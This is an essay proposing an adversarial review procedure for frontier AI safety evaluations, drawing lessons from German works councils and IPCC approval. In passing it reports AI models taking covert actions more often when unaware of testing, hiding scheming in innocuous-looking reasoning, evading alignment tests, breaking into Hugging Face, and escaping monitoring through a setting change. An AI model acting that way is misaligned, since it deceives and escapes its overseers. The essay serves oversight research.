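German employees have something close to a veto over software that could monitor them. In workplaces with at least five permanent employees, staff can elect a works council, and the employer needs the council's agreement for some decisions, a right called "co-determination". These include introducing technical systems "designed" to monitor behaviour or performance. Courts have long interpreted "designed" broadly. According to the legal publisher Haufe, a system qualifies if it makes monitoring possible, even if the employer doesn't intend to monitor anyone. The law firm CMS advises in *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* that a new AI system, or an AI component inside other software, will regularly fall under the right.

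Where the council's right applies, the employer has to wait until the two sides agree or a conciliation board rules, and the council can ask a court to stop an employer that goes ahead alone. In *1 ABR 43/12*, decided by Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) in 2013, an employer had used Google Maps to check a travel claim and later formally warned the employee for overstating the distance. The council wanted the company to stop using Google Maps until this process was complete, but it lost because a person, not the software, had done the checking.

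If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a labour court names a neutral chair if they can't agree on one. The chair votes only if the other members fail to reach a majority. The board's ruling takes the place of an agreement, so a council can delay and bargain but can't withhold its consent indefinitely.

Courts can also overturn the board's decisions. One board had allowed an employer to record and analyse each step of its employees' work throughout the day. The Bundesarbeitsgericht struck this down in *1 ABR 46/15* (2017) as a serious intrusion on employees' personality rights, more than four years after the first court had ruled. The court's *1 ABR 16/23* (2024) concerned headsets that let supervisors listen to staff talking to each other. It held that the system needed co-determination even though it recorded nothing.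 The local council that had sued still lost, after more than two and a half years in the courts, because the right belonged to the company's central works council. Most negotiations never reach a court, so these cases show only how slow a dispute can get.

Since 2021, the law has also treated an outside expert as necessary when a council has to assess an AI system, so the council no longer has to prove it needs one (Schmidt 2025, *BR-Rechte beim Personalmanagement mit KI*). The council must still agree the details with the employer, according to slides by Möllenkamp of the Lübeck labour court. Expertise matters because people with a veto may object to the wrong thing. CMS reports that councils often react defensively to Microsoft's Copilot because it is labelled "artificial intelligence".

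The right has limits. In January 2024, a Hamburg court refused to bar a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the company could not see what they did in those accounts.

Employers want the council's right narrowed. BVAU, an association of company employment lawyers, complains that a mass of new software, updates and upgrades overwhelms every company, and wants the right to cover only systems meant for monitoring. The digital industry association Bitkom called for faster conciliation (Bitkom, 2021) and later asked lawmakers to restrict the right to cases where an employer actually uses data for monitoring (Bitkom, 2023). These groups speak for one side, but the problem with updates is real. vbw's *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2025), a model agreement from Bavarian employers, sensibly lets an existing agreement cover updates to an AI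 system unless they fundamentally change something over which the council has a say.

AI developers and critics could likewise agree on one protocol for a series of models. They would then argue about which changes between models are fundamental, and the latest change to a frontier model might often qualify.

An elected council's consent probably makes staff more willing to accept new software, but this is much harder to measure than a delay.

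### Governments approve climate science line by line

Each of the 195 member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) can delay the panel's most widely read documents, its short summaries for policymakers. Scientists write the reports. Governments accept the long chapters without discussing every line (IPCC 2024), but they must approve each sentence of the summaries. De Pryck describes the procedure in *Governmental Approval*.

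1. The meeting opens a sentence or figure for discussion, and the authors answer delegates' comments from a podium.
2. If a few delegations are still unhappy, they meet the authors informally in a "huddle". If many are, they form a contact group with two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.
3. Any compromise goes back to the full meeting, which accepts it once nobody else asks to speak.
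4. If the talks fail, governments can delete the passage or record the disagreement.

Authors also have some power to block changes. According to Hughes's *The Politics of Approval* (2024), they judge whether new wording is consistent with the underlying report. When governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 synthesis report, the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

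In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) measured how the procedure changes the text by comparing drafts with final versions of eight summaries. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. In one summary they counted 886 revisions, 598 of which the summary's authors had made before the meeting, mostly for clarity, rigour and explanation. One of the researchers, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the group that wrote that summary, so he had some interest in a favourable answer. The counts still suggest that written comments can achieve a lot, although the summary's authors knew that the same governments would have to approve the text later.

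The big cuts came where governments had most at stake. The 2014 summary on reducing emissions lost figures that grouped countries by region or income, and its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Governments were negotiating the Paris Agreement at the time. More often, governments make a point less prominent instead of cutting it. In 2023, India, China, Saudi Arabia and others wanted to delete a mention of carbon dioxide and methane, and delegates moved the contribution of each gas to a footnote.

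Authors can protect a finding by preparing for objections. *Changing climate change* describes how, in 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed including a carbon budget, a limit on total emissions. The authors had heard about the opposition in advance and prepared their defence. The carbon budget stayed in the summary, though it was reportedly the last part to be approved.

The IPCC's approval meeting in March 2023 finished two days late. Many delegates who couldn't change their flights had already left, including many from developing countries, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). They had the same formal right to object as everyone else but could not stay to use it. Small campaign groups would face the same problem in a long dispute with an AI developer.

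In return, the summaries carry unusual authority. De Pryck calls government approval one of the main reasons policymakers see the IPCC as highly legitimate, and other environmental bodies have copied the method. But approval commits a government to little. In 2018 the United States approved a summary on 1.5°C of warming and had the minutes record that it was not endorsing all the findings.

Governments have done much worse at agreeing when to publish the next set of IPCC reports. They settled earlier timetables with little difficulty, but this dispute has lasted nearly three years (Varadhan, *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*, 2026). A majority wants all three main reports out in 2028, in time for a formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement (Carbon Brief, *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history*, 2025). A smaller group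 that includes India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya wants more time, arguing that a rushed schedule would harm the science and overburden developing countries. An observer from the Quaker UN Office thought some of these governments' concerns were genuine, but noted that small island states and many of the poorest countries, which have even less capacity, had not raised the same objections.

When no decision is reached, the default favours the smaller group. In April 2026 the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said governments had to decide by the end of the year if the reports were to appear by the end of 2028 (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). An October meeting ended without a decision. On 4 December governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until their next in-person meeting (Basu, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, 2026). If Skea was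 right, the objectors have probably got the delay they wanted without persuading the others.

The IPCC's principles (IPCC 1998, later amended) require governments to try to reach consensus. If they fail on a procedural question, they can vote under the rules of the World Meteorological Organization, but they haven't done so. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that in March 2026 Saudi Arabia proposed requiring consensus for procedural decisions too, and the Netherlands opposed any wider requirement.

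### Is anything less than a veto enough?

METR's experience with gpt-oss is a good argument for a veto, because OpenAI could turn down METR's advice and keep its danger thresholds secret. If OpenAI had needed METR's approval of the test plan to release the model, it would have had to disclose its thresholds or wait. Developers can already block evaluations by redacting evidence or withdrawing from an arrangement, so a critic's veto might seem only fair. The critic might rarely need to use it, because a developer that expected a refusal would consult her early, much as IPCC authors look for governments' "red lines" before a meeting.

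However, if the developer can already withhold the evidence, letting the critic reject the test means that either of them can prevent a result. It would make more sense to let a neutral person overrule both of them.

A veto also gives AI developers a reason to bribe whoever holds it. If a model can be released without an agreed evaluation protocol, its developer needs only one cooperative veto-holder to block an unwelcome test. If release has to wait for an agreed protocol, a competitor needs only one to delay the model. Either developer could offer a grant, a job or a favour in return, and the deal would be easy to hide if the veto-holder didn't have to give reasons.

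Most critics would not have to answer to anyone for a bad veto. Unlike members of a works council, who face elections, a research group or campaign answers mainly to its funders. If its veto kept a useful medical model from patients, or removed a test that would have caught a real danger, the people affected could not appeal the decision or vote the group out.

These are strong reasons against an absolute veto, and neither the German nor the IPCC arrangement really provides one. A conciliation board can overrule a works council, and the IPCC can record a government's disagreement and proceed. The publication timetable shows what can happen when governments insist on consensus and some of them are willing to accept deadlock.

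### Weaker powers that still count

Several weaker powers would still make it costly for a developer to ignore a critic.

| Power | What a refusal does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspensive veto | Delays the protocol for a fixed period | An opponent that wants delay will always use it |
| Qualified majority | Counts as one vote against | The others can outvote the only party that has noticed a danger |
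| Objection with a ruling | Sends the dispute to an adjudicator | A weak or biased adjudicator spoils everything |
| Mandatory published dissent | Puts the critic's reasons in the official report | The developer can go ahead anyway |

The House of Lords has a suspensive veto, which lets it delay most bills by about a year but not stop them. For an AI evaluation, a delay of ten working days would be more realistic. Four opponents who used their vetoes one after another could still hold up a test for eight weeks, so the delays would have to run at the same time. A suspensive veto gives people time to find a compromise or alert the public, but it does little for a critic if the developer is happy to wait out the delay.

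A qualified majority works better with many voters who have different interests, as in MLPerf, where excluding a deceptive entry takes two-thirds of the submitters. A frontier evaluation might have only four or five parties, and whoever chose them would largely decide the vote. The parties could reasonably vote on how to count runs in which a model cheated, since several rules are defensible, but a vote can't establish whether the scoring code has a bug.

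An adjudicator can look at the bug and require both sides to give reasons, which exposes a weak objection more quickly than a vote would. American courts have used special masters this way, and German conciliation boards do something similar, with the chair breaking ties. This gives the chair a great deal of power, and it helps that a court can appoint one if the parties can't agree. The load-monitoring case shows that a board can get an important question wrong, so someone should be able to review its rulings.

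Publishing an opponent's dissent takes little effort and could be combined with any of the other options. The IPCC requires lead authors to record scientifically valid views that they can't reconcile with the consensus (Skea 2025, slides). De Pryck found that governments usually avoid being named in a summary and prefer to put their reservations in the minutes. A critic who had to sign her dissent might similarly hesitate to submit a weak one. The developer should not be able to redact a dissent for being unfavourable, though a neutral person might need to remove hazardous details.

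The best way to settle most disputes over a protocol seems to be a short pause followed by a binding ruling, with the loser's dissent published. This is roughly the German arrangement with a deadline added. The developer has to answer a critic's objections, but a rival can't use them to delay the evaluation indefinitely.

A critic should have an absolute veto only over the use of her name. If her objection to a test is overruled, the developer may still run the test but should not be able to tell the public that she agreed to it.

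## How would an adversarial review of a frontier safety evaluation run?

No developer appears to have put a frontier evaluation through a full adversarial review, so the procedure below is an illustration and its durations are rough estimates. Opponents get a fixed time to object, an adjudicator makes the final decision, and the losing side can publish a dissent. Suppose a developer wants to let its staff use a new model widely and then release it. A safety critic and a sceptic of AI risk both have standing, and each sends two people.

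| Step | Who acts | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 1. File the claim and the protocol | Developer | 1 |
| 2. Admit the adverse parties | Adjudicator | 3 |
| 3. Inspect the materials under confidentiality | Adverse parties | 10 |
| 4. File objections and rival tasks | Adverse parties | 5 |
| 5. Rule on the objections, with reasons | Adjudicator | 5 |
| 6. Run the test under observation | Neutral body | 10 |
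| 7. Publish the results with any dissents | Neutral body | 5 |

That comes to 39 working days, or about eight weeks. MLPerf's submitters get from upload to publication in 26 days, but they agree on the test beforehand. If the parties reused this protocol for the developer's next model, they would only have to argue about what had changed, and might finish in five weeks.

### The choices at each step

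The developer could file a broad claim, such as that the model can't cause severe harm, or a narrow one, such as that it succeeds on fewer than 10% of a defined class of hacking tasks. Opponents can only test the narrow claim, but the public cares about the broad one, so the filing should contain both, along with the assumptions that connect them. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulation should require developers to state and justify such assumptions, including that they have considered all the important threats, that their stand-in tasks resemble the real danger, and that they have brought out the model's full ability. The paper argues that developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well, which gives opponents a list of things to dispute.

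An open call for opponents could bring in people nobody had thought of, such as users harmed by an earlier model, but checking their backgrounds would take weeks. Reviewers from a pre-vetted pool could start within three days, though they might grow too comfortable with developers they see every few months. The adjudicator could draw the technical reviewers from the pool and let anyone else suggest threats for them to consider.

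During the inspection, the developer could hand over everything or only what reviewers request. Handing over everything makes documents harder to withhold, but the developer could bury an important one among the rest. If reviewers have to ask, they can't request a document they don't know exists. A standard list (tasks, scoring code, elicitation records and transcripts of practice runs) with a right to ask for more would reduce both problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers grant evaluators' requests unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they share the reason. Ten days is tight, because four people would put in only about two person-months, half of what the outside review of DeepMind's safety case took.

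A table in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) could serve as a model form for objections. It lists objections to a worked safety case, along with the claim each one attacks, whether anyone has resolved it, and how much it matters. One unresolved, high-weight objection is that an AI might act faster than its overseers can respond. The paper warns that an unresolved objection is not in itself evidence that the case will fail. An adjudicator needs the same rule, because a rival can always think of another objection. Limiting each party to ten objections would force it to choose its strongest, but could exclude a real fault.

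The challenger should send its rival tasks to the neutral body, because the developer could train on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also have secrets to protect, including held-out test sets. Nobody can write 100 good hacking tasks in 15 days, so the challenger would have to have most of them written beforehand.

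A panel of three is less likely than a single adjudicator to misunderstand a technical point and harder for a company to influence, but it would cost more and be slower. Five days is enough only if the panel reads the materials while the parties do. Appeals should wait until after the run, because otherwise a party that wants delay will always appeal.

The developer's staff know how to run the model, but they could learn the secret tasks or quietly change a setting. Neutral operators working on the developer's own computers would reduce both risks without moving the model's weights. They would need extra time in their schedule, since outside investigations tend to run longer than planned. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, planned to spend two days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in and stayed for six.

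The neutral body's final report should give separate results for each side's tasks and let each party sign a short dissent. Evidence from employees needs its own rule. Mowshowitz quotes the terms of Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, under which Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms protect the company from rumours, but an employee's warning about something that left no record might never reach the public.

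### Twelve out of a hundred

In this invented example, the developer claims that its model succeeds on fewer than 10% of tasks that require it to break into a company's network without human help.

| Who wrote the tasks | Tasks | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Challenger | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Neutral body (held out) | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| All together | 300 | 37 | 12.3% |

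The developer's and the challenger's results are 15 percentage points apart. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points,

so the gap is more than three standard errors and is unlikely to be chance. The two sides have written different kinds of task. Perhaps the developer chose networks with unusually good defences, and the challenger chose ones that a hobbyist could break into. They really disagree about which networks matter, and the pooled figure of 12.3% averages that disagreement away.

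The pooled figure also favors whichever side has the resources to write more tasks. If the developer had written 300 tasks and the model had solved 5% of them, the total would be (15 + 20 + 12) / 500, or 9.4%, and the claim would appear to hold. If the challenger had written 300 instead, and the model had solved them at the same rate as the challenger's actual tasks, the total would be 15.4%.

The neutral body's tasks are a better guide, but there are too few of them. With 12 successes in 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6% to 20%, so the true rate could easily be on either side of the threshold. To get a margin of two percentage points, the neutral body would need

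n = 1.96² × 0.12 × 0.88 / 0.02² ≈ 1,000 tasks.

Running the same 100 tasks ten times each would measure the model's ability on those tasks more precisely, but the claim is about the whole class of tasks. Running 1,000 different tasks would cost $2 million at an invented price of $2,000 each. Even then, a result of 11% would be inconclusive.

Adding more tasks also wouldn't settle which networks belong in the class. The adjudicator should decide that in step 5, for example by ruling that half the networks must have up-to-date defences. Otherwise, the neutral body makes the most important choice in the dispute without hearing either side.

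### Who has to prove the claim?

If the evidence can't settle the matter, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The table assumes that the party with the burden must prove its case with 95% confidence on the 100 held-out tasks.

| Rule | Successes needed | Outcome at 12 successes |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must show that the rate is below 10% | 4 or fewer | The claim fails |
| The challenger must show that the rate is above 10% | 16 or more | The claim stands |
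| The more probable side wins | 9 or fewer for the developer, 10 or more for the challenger | The claim fails |

If the test produces between 5 and 15 successes, neither side can prove its case. The last rule assumes that every rate was equally likely before the test. Under that assumption, after 12 successes there is about a 79% probability that the rate is above 10%.

The parties have to choose the rule for deciding who wins before the run, because once they had seen the result, each would find good reasons for the rule that favored it.

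Both stricter rules produce errors. If the developer has the burden of proof, a model with a true rate of 5%, half the 10% threshold, would fail 56% of the time. If the challenger has it, a model with a true rate of 15% would pass 57% of the time.

For a severe danger, the developer should have the burden of proof. It controls the model, gains from the release, and can pay for more tasks if it thinks the sample is too small. With 1,000 tasks, it could pass with up to 84 successes, compared with 4 in a sample of 100. The EU's code of practice is somewhat similar in that it requires safety margins that allow for the uncertainty of an assessment, as Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) explains. A failed claim need not block the model, because the developer could add safeguards and file a different claim.

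The burden of proof should be different for individual objections. A challenger who says the model is sandbagging should have to produce some evidence, such as a jump in performance after a little extra training, before the developer has to answer. If suspicion alone were enough, the developer would have to prove that nothing was wrong.

### Models that notice the test

Apollo Research reports that OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 24.2% of the time when researchers removed its written reasoning about being tested, up from 13.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. If the developer had claimed a rate below 20%, the model's awareness of the test could have determined whether the results supported that claim.

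An adjudicator could order the test run twice, once normally and once with the model's awareness of the test altered, and publish both figures. For the altered run, the operators would need to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary access doesn't allow. Reading the reasoning doesn't always reveal test awareness. When Anthropic looked inside its Mythos Preview model, it found unwritten signs of test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written ones. A developer could fairly object that altering a model's internal workings may change more than its awareness of the test, so the altered result shouldn't automatically replace the ordinary one.

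The challenger could also ask the neutral body to try the protocol on a model known to be misaligned. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, although it was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. If the protocol passes such a model, the parties should fix the protocol before using it on a new one.

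### Objections during training and internal use

A review just before release would come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that developers must be able to make to continue safely, each about models subverting the developers' controls. Apollo is now examining all four at OpenAI, and an opponent could object to any of them.

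| The developer's claim | A possible objection | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Some training tasks gave points for tampering with the scorer | Draw a random sample of the training tasks and try to cheat on them |
| Strong tests did not bring out subversion | The tests were weak, or the model recognised them | Let the challenger add tests, and suppress the model's awareness |
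| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | The monitoring did not cover all of that use | Trace whether each kind of agent activity reaches the monitor |
| Someone would notice subversive reasoning | The model can reason without writing it down | Plant known examples and count how many the monitors catch |

Evidence supports some of these objections. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that its review of training tasks missed some problematic ones before training began. During METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic, a METR staff member found that changing one setting could exclude an agent's traffic from monitoring, because the system no longer recognised it as coming from Claude Code.

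Gaps like this make "never" a hard word to defend. If nobody sees an attempt in n sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If monitoring covers only a share c of the sessions and catches a share d of the attempts in them, the limit rises to

3 / (n × c × d).

Suppose the developer records 100,000 sessions without an alert, but its monitoring covers only 90% of them and catches half the attempts in those it covers. The rate of attempts could then be as high as one in 15,000 sessions. If staff ran a million sessions a month, that would allow up to 67 attempts a month. An adjudicator could require the developer to claim a maximum rate instead of "never", and let the opponent dispute the coverage and detection figures.

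An opponent could also challenge OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star", and its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. The opponent could try to break out of the container that holds a model, check whether staff follow the written practices, or propose a different cause for an incident.

OpenAI wants this kind of documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but few developers would stop a run for eight weeks while opponents read it. They could continue training but hold the model back from the next stage, such as wider internal use, until the review ended. This would disrupt development less than a pause, but it wouldn't prevent harm before that stage. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. A serious objection about containment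 should therefore be grounds for stopping training and testing for a few days.

Challengers could also submit their tests before training begins, and the developer could run them at agreed points along the way. Charnock and colleagues note that such tests can run alongside training without delaying it. The tests could catch things that a test of the finished model would miss. OpenAI's o3 wrote about being tested in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in more than 20% later. Signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear from view as a model learns to make its stated reasoning look innocuous.

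### When the model changes every week

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when they change. In the invented example, the result might hold only for this version of the model, with a given set of tools and a cap of 30 million tokens per task.

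Certain changes would then trigger a new review. Charnock and colleagues suggest triggers such as a large gain in capability, more computing power during use, new tools, wider permissions or a serious incident. AISI adds developments outside the developer, such as new agent software that gets more out of an old model. Most of the other triggers are visible only inside the developer, so opponents would depend on it to report them. A developer that failed to report one should lose the right to rely on the earlier result.

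Small updates need only a retest, which would take a few days. Suppose the next version of the model solves 20 of the same 100 held-out tasks instead of 12. The neutral body can compare the versions task by task. If the new version solves nine tasks that the old one failed and fails one that the old one solved, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. If each version had been tested on a separate set of tasks, the difference would be only about 1.6 standard errors. The retest can therefore show that the model has probably improved, even though 100 tasks are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. It works only if the developer still hasn't seen the tasks.

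### Disputes over elicitation

A success is stronger evidence of what a model can do than a failure is of what it can't. If the challenger gets the model to break into a network with a better scaffold, the developer's failure to do so no longer matters much. The challenger should therefore get a budget to try its own methods, as long as those methods stay within what the protocol assumes a real attacker could do.

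The protocol must also specify which scaffold the neutral body will use on the held-out tasks. If it runs both sides' scaffolds and reports only the higher score, luck will inflate the result. On 100 tasks with a true success rate of 10%, taking the higher score from two equally good scaffolds adds about 1.7 percentage points on average if their scores vary independently. The neutral body could avoid this by using separate practice tasks to choose the scaffold.

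Computing can be a large part of a review's cost. In the OpenAI investigation, METR and Redwood used AI to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, at a cost of roughly $400,000. A critic who had to pay that much would probably drop the objection.

### Which evaluations suit the procedure?

The full procedure makes sense when a mistake would be costly and the developer can afford to wait.

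| Evaluation | Suitable review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First test of a new danger threshold | Full procedure | Later models can reuse the protocol |
| Release of weights that anyone can download | Full procedure | The developer can't take them back |
| Wider internal use of a new model | Full procedure for the protocol, five weeks for each later model | Staff may already depend on the model |
| Checks during training | Tests submitted in advance | Training would outrun the objections |
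| Routine update | Quick retest on held-out tasks | Eight weeks could outlast the version |
| Incident in progress | Reviewers already on site, with objections afterwards | Delay could let the harm spread |
| Weapons-related knowledge | Closed procedure with cleared reviewers | The tasks and answers are hazardous |

In a closed procedure, opponents would choose representatives with security clearance, and the public would see the method, the scores and a dissent, but not the questions. The developer may need outsiders for this work anyway. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outside assessment can be particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the data or expertise. But few sceptics or campaigners have clearance, so the opponent would probably be weaker than in an open review.

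### Cheaper alternatives

A developer could simply invite several independent evaluators. METR's pilot at Anthropic took one person three weeks and still found gaps in the company's monitoring. OpenAI has now brought in four organisations, but their subjects only partly overlap. For example, METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work.

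Evaluators can give conflicting answers only if they examine the same question. Suppose each has a 50% chance of missing a particular fault. Three who worked independently would all miss it one time in eight, but three who shared the same assumptions might all miss it half the time. If they disagreed, readers would usefully learn that the answer was uncertain, but nobody would have the authority to order another test.

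Random assignment addresses a different problem, the developer's power to choose its examiner. When industrial plants in Gujarat hired their own pollution auditors, the auditors reported that only 7% exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, put the true figure at 59%. Their experiment randomly assigned auditors to 233 of 473 plants, and in the second year those auditors could also earn a bonus for accuracy, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that promotes evidence about development programmes.

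Some AI rules resemble the old system in Gujarat. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year for an independent audit of compliance. A developer that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one. A public body could assign the auditor instead, at little extra cost.

Gujarat's rechecks of the auditors' readings would be harder to copy. An inspector can go back to a chimney and measure the same pollutant, but an inspector who rescored METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol could justify a result of either 11 hours or 270 hours. Random assignment would work best for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a company's monitoring covers all its agents. A randomly chosen auditor could still be wrong about less clear-cut questions, and without an opponent nobody would have much reason to point out the error.

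Rewards for finding flaws cost little when there are few to find. Software companies have long paid strangers to report security holes. In 2024, researchers at the University of Bern started a similar programme, ERROR, for published science. It pays reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check a paper and up to 2,500 more if they find serious errors. The basic fee matters because it also pays for careful checks that find nothing.

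A developer could pay reviewers for finding faults in its evaluations, with a larger reward for a fault that moves a result across a danger threshold. Reviewers might then have found the errors in ProtocolQA, the biology test that OpenAI had to correct and rerun for gpt-oss. The people who wrote a test would have to be ineligible, since they could plant a mistake and share the reward with a friend. The developer would also have to keep held-out tasks out of the scheme, or at least show them only to a few vetted reviewers.

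Rewards work well for faults that anyone can confirm, such as a wrong answer key or a bug in the scoring code. They are much less useful when a critic thinks the developer has tested for the wrong danger. Someone would have to decide whether the critic was right before paying, and a developer that made this decision would be judging an objection to its own test.
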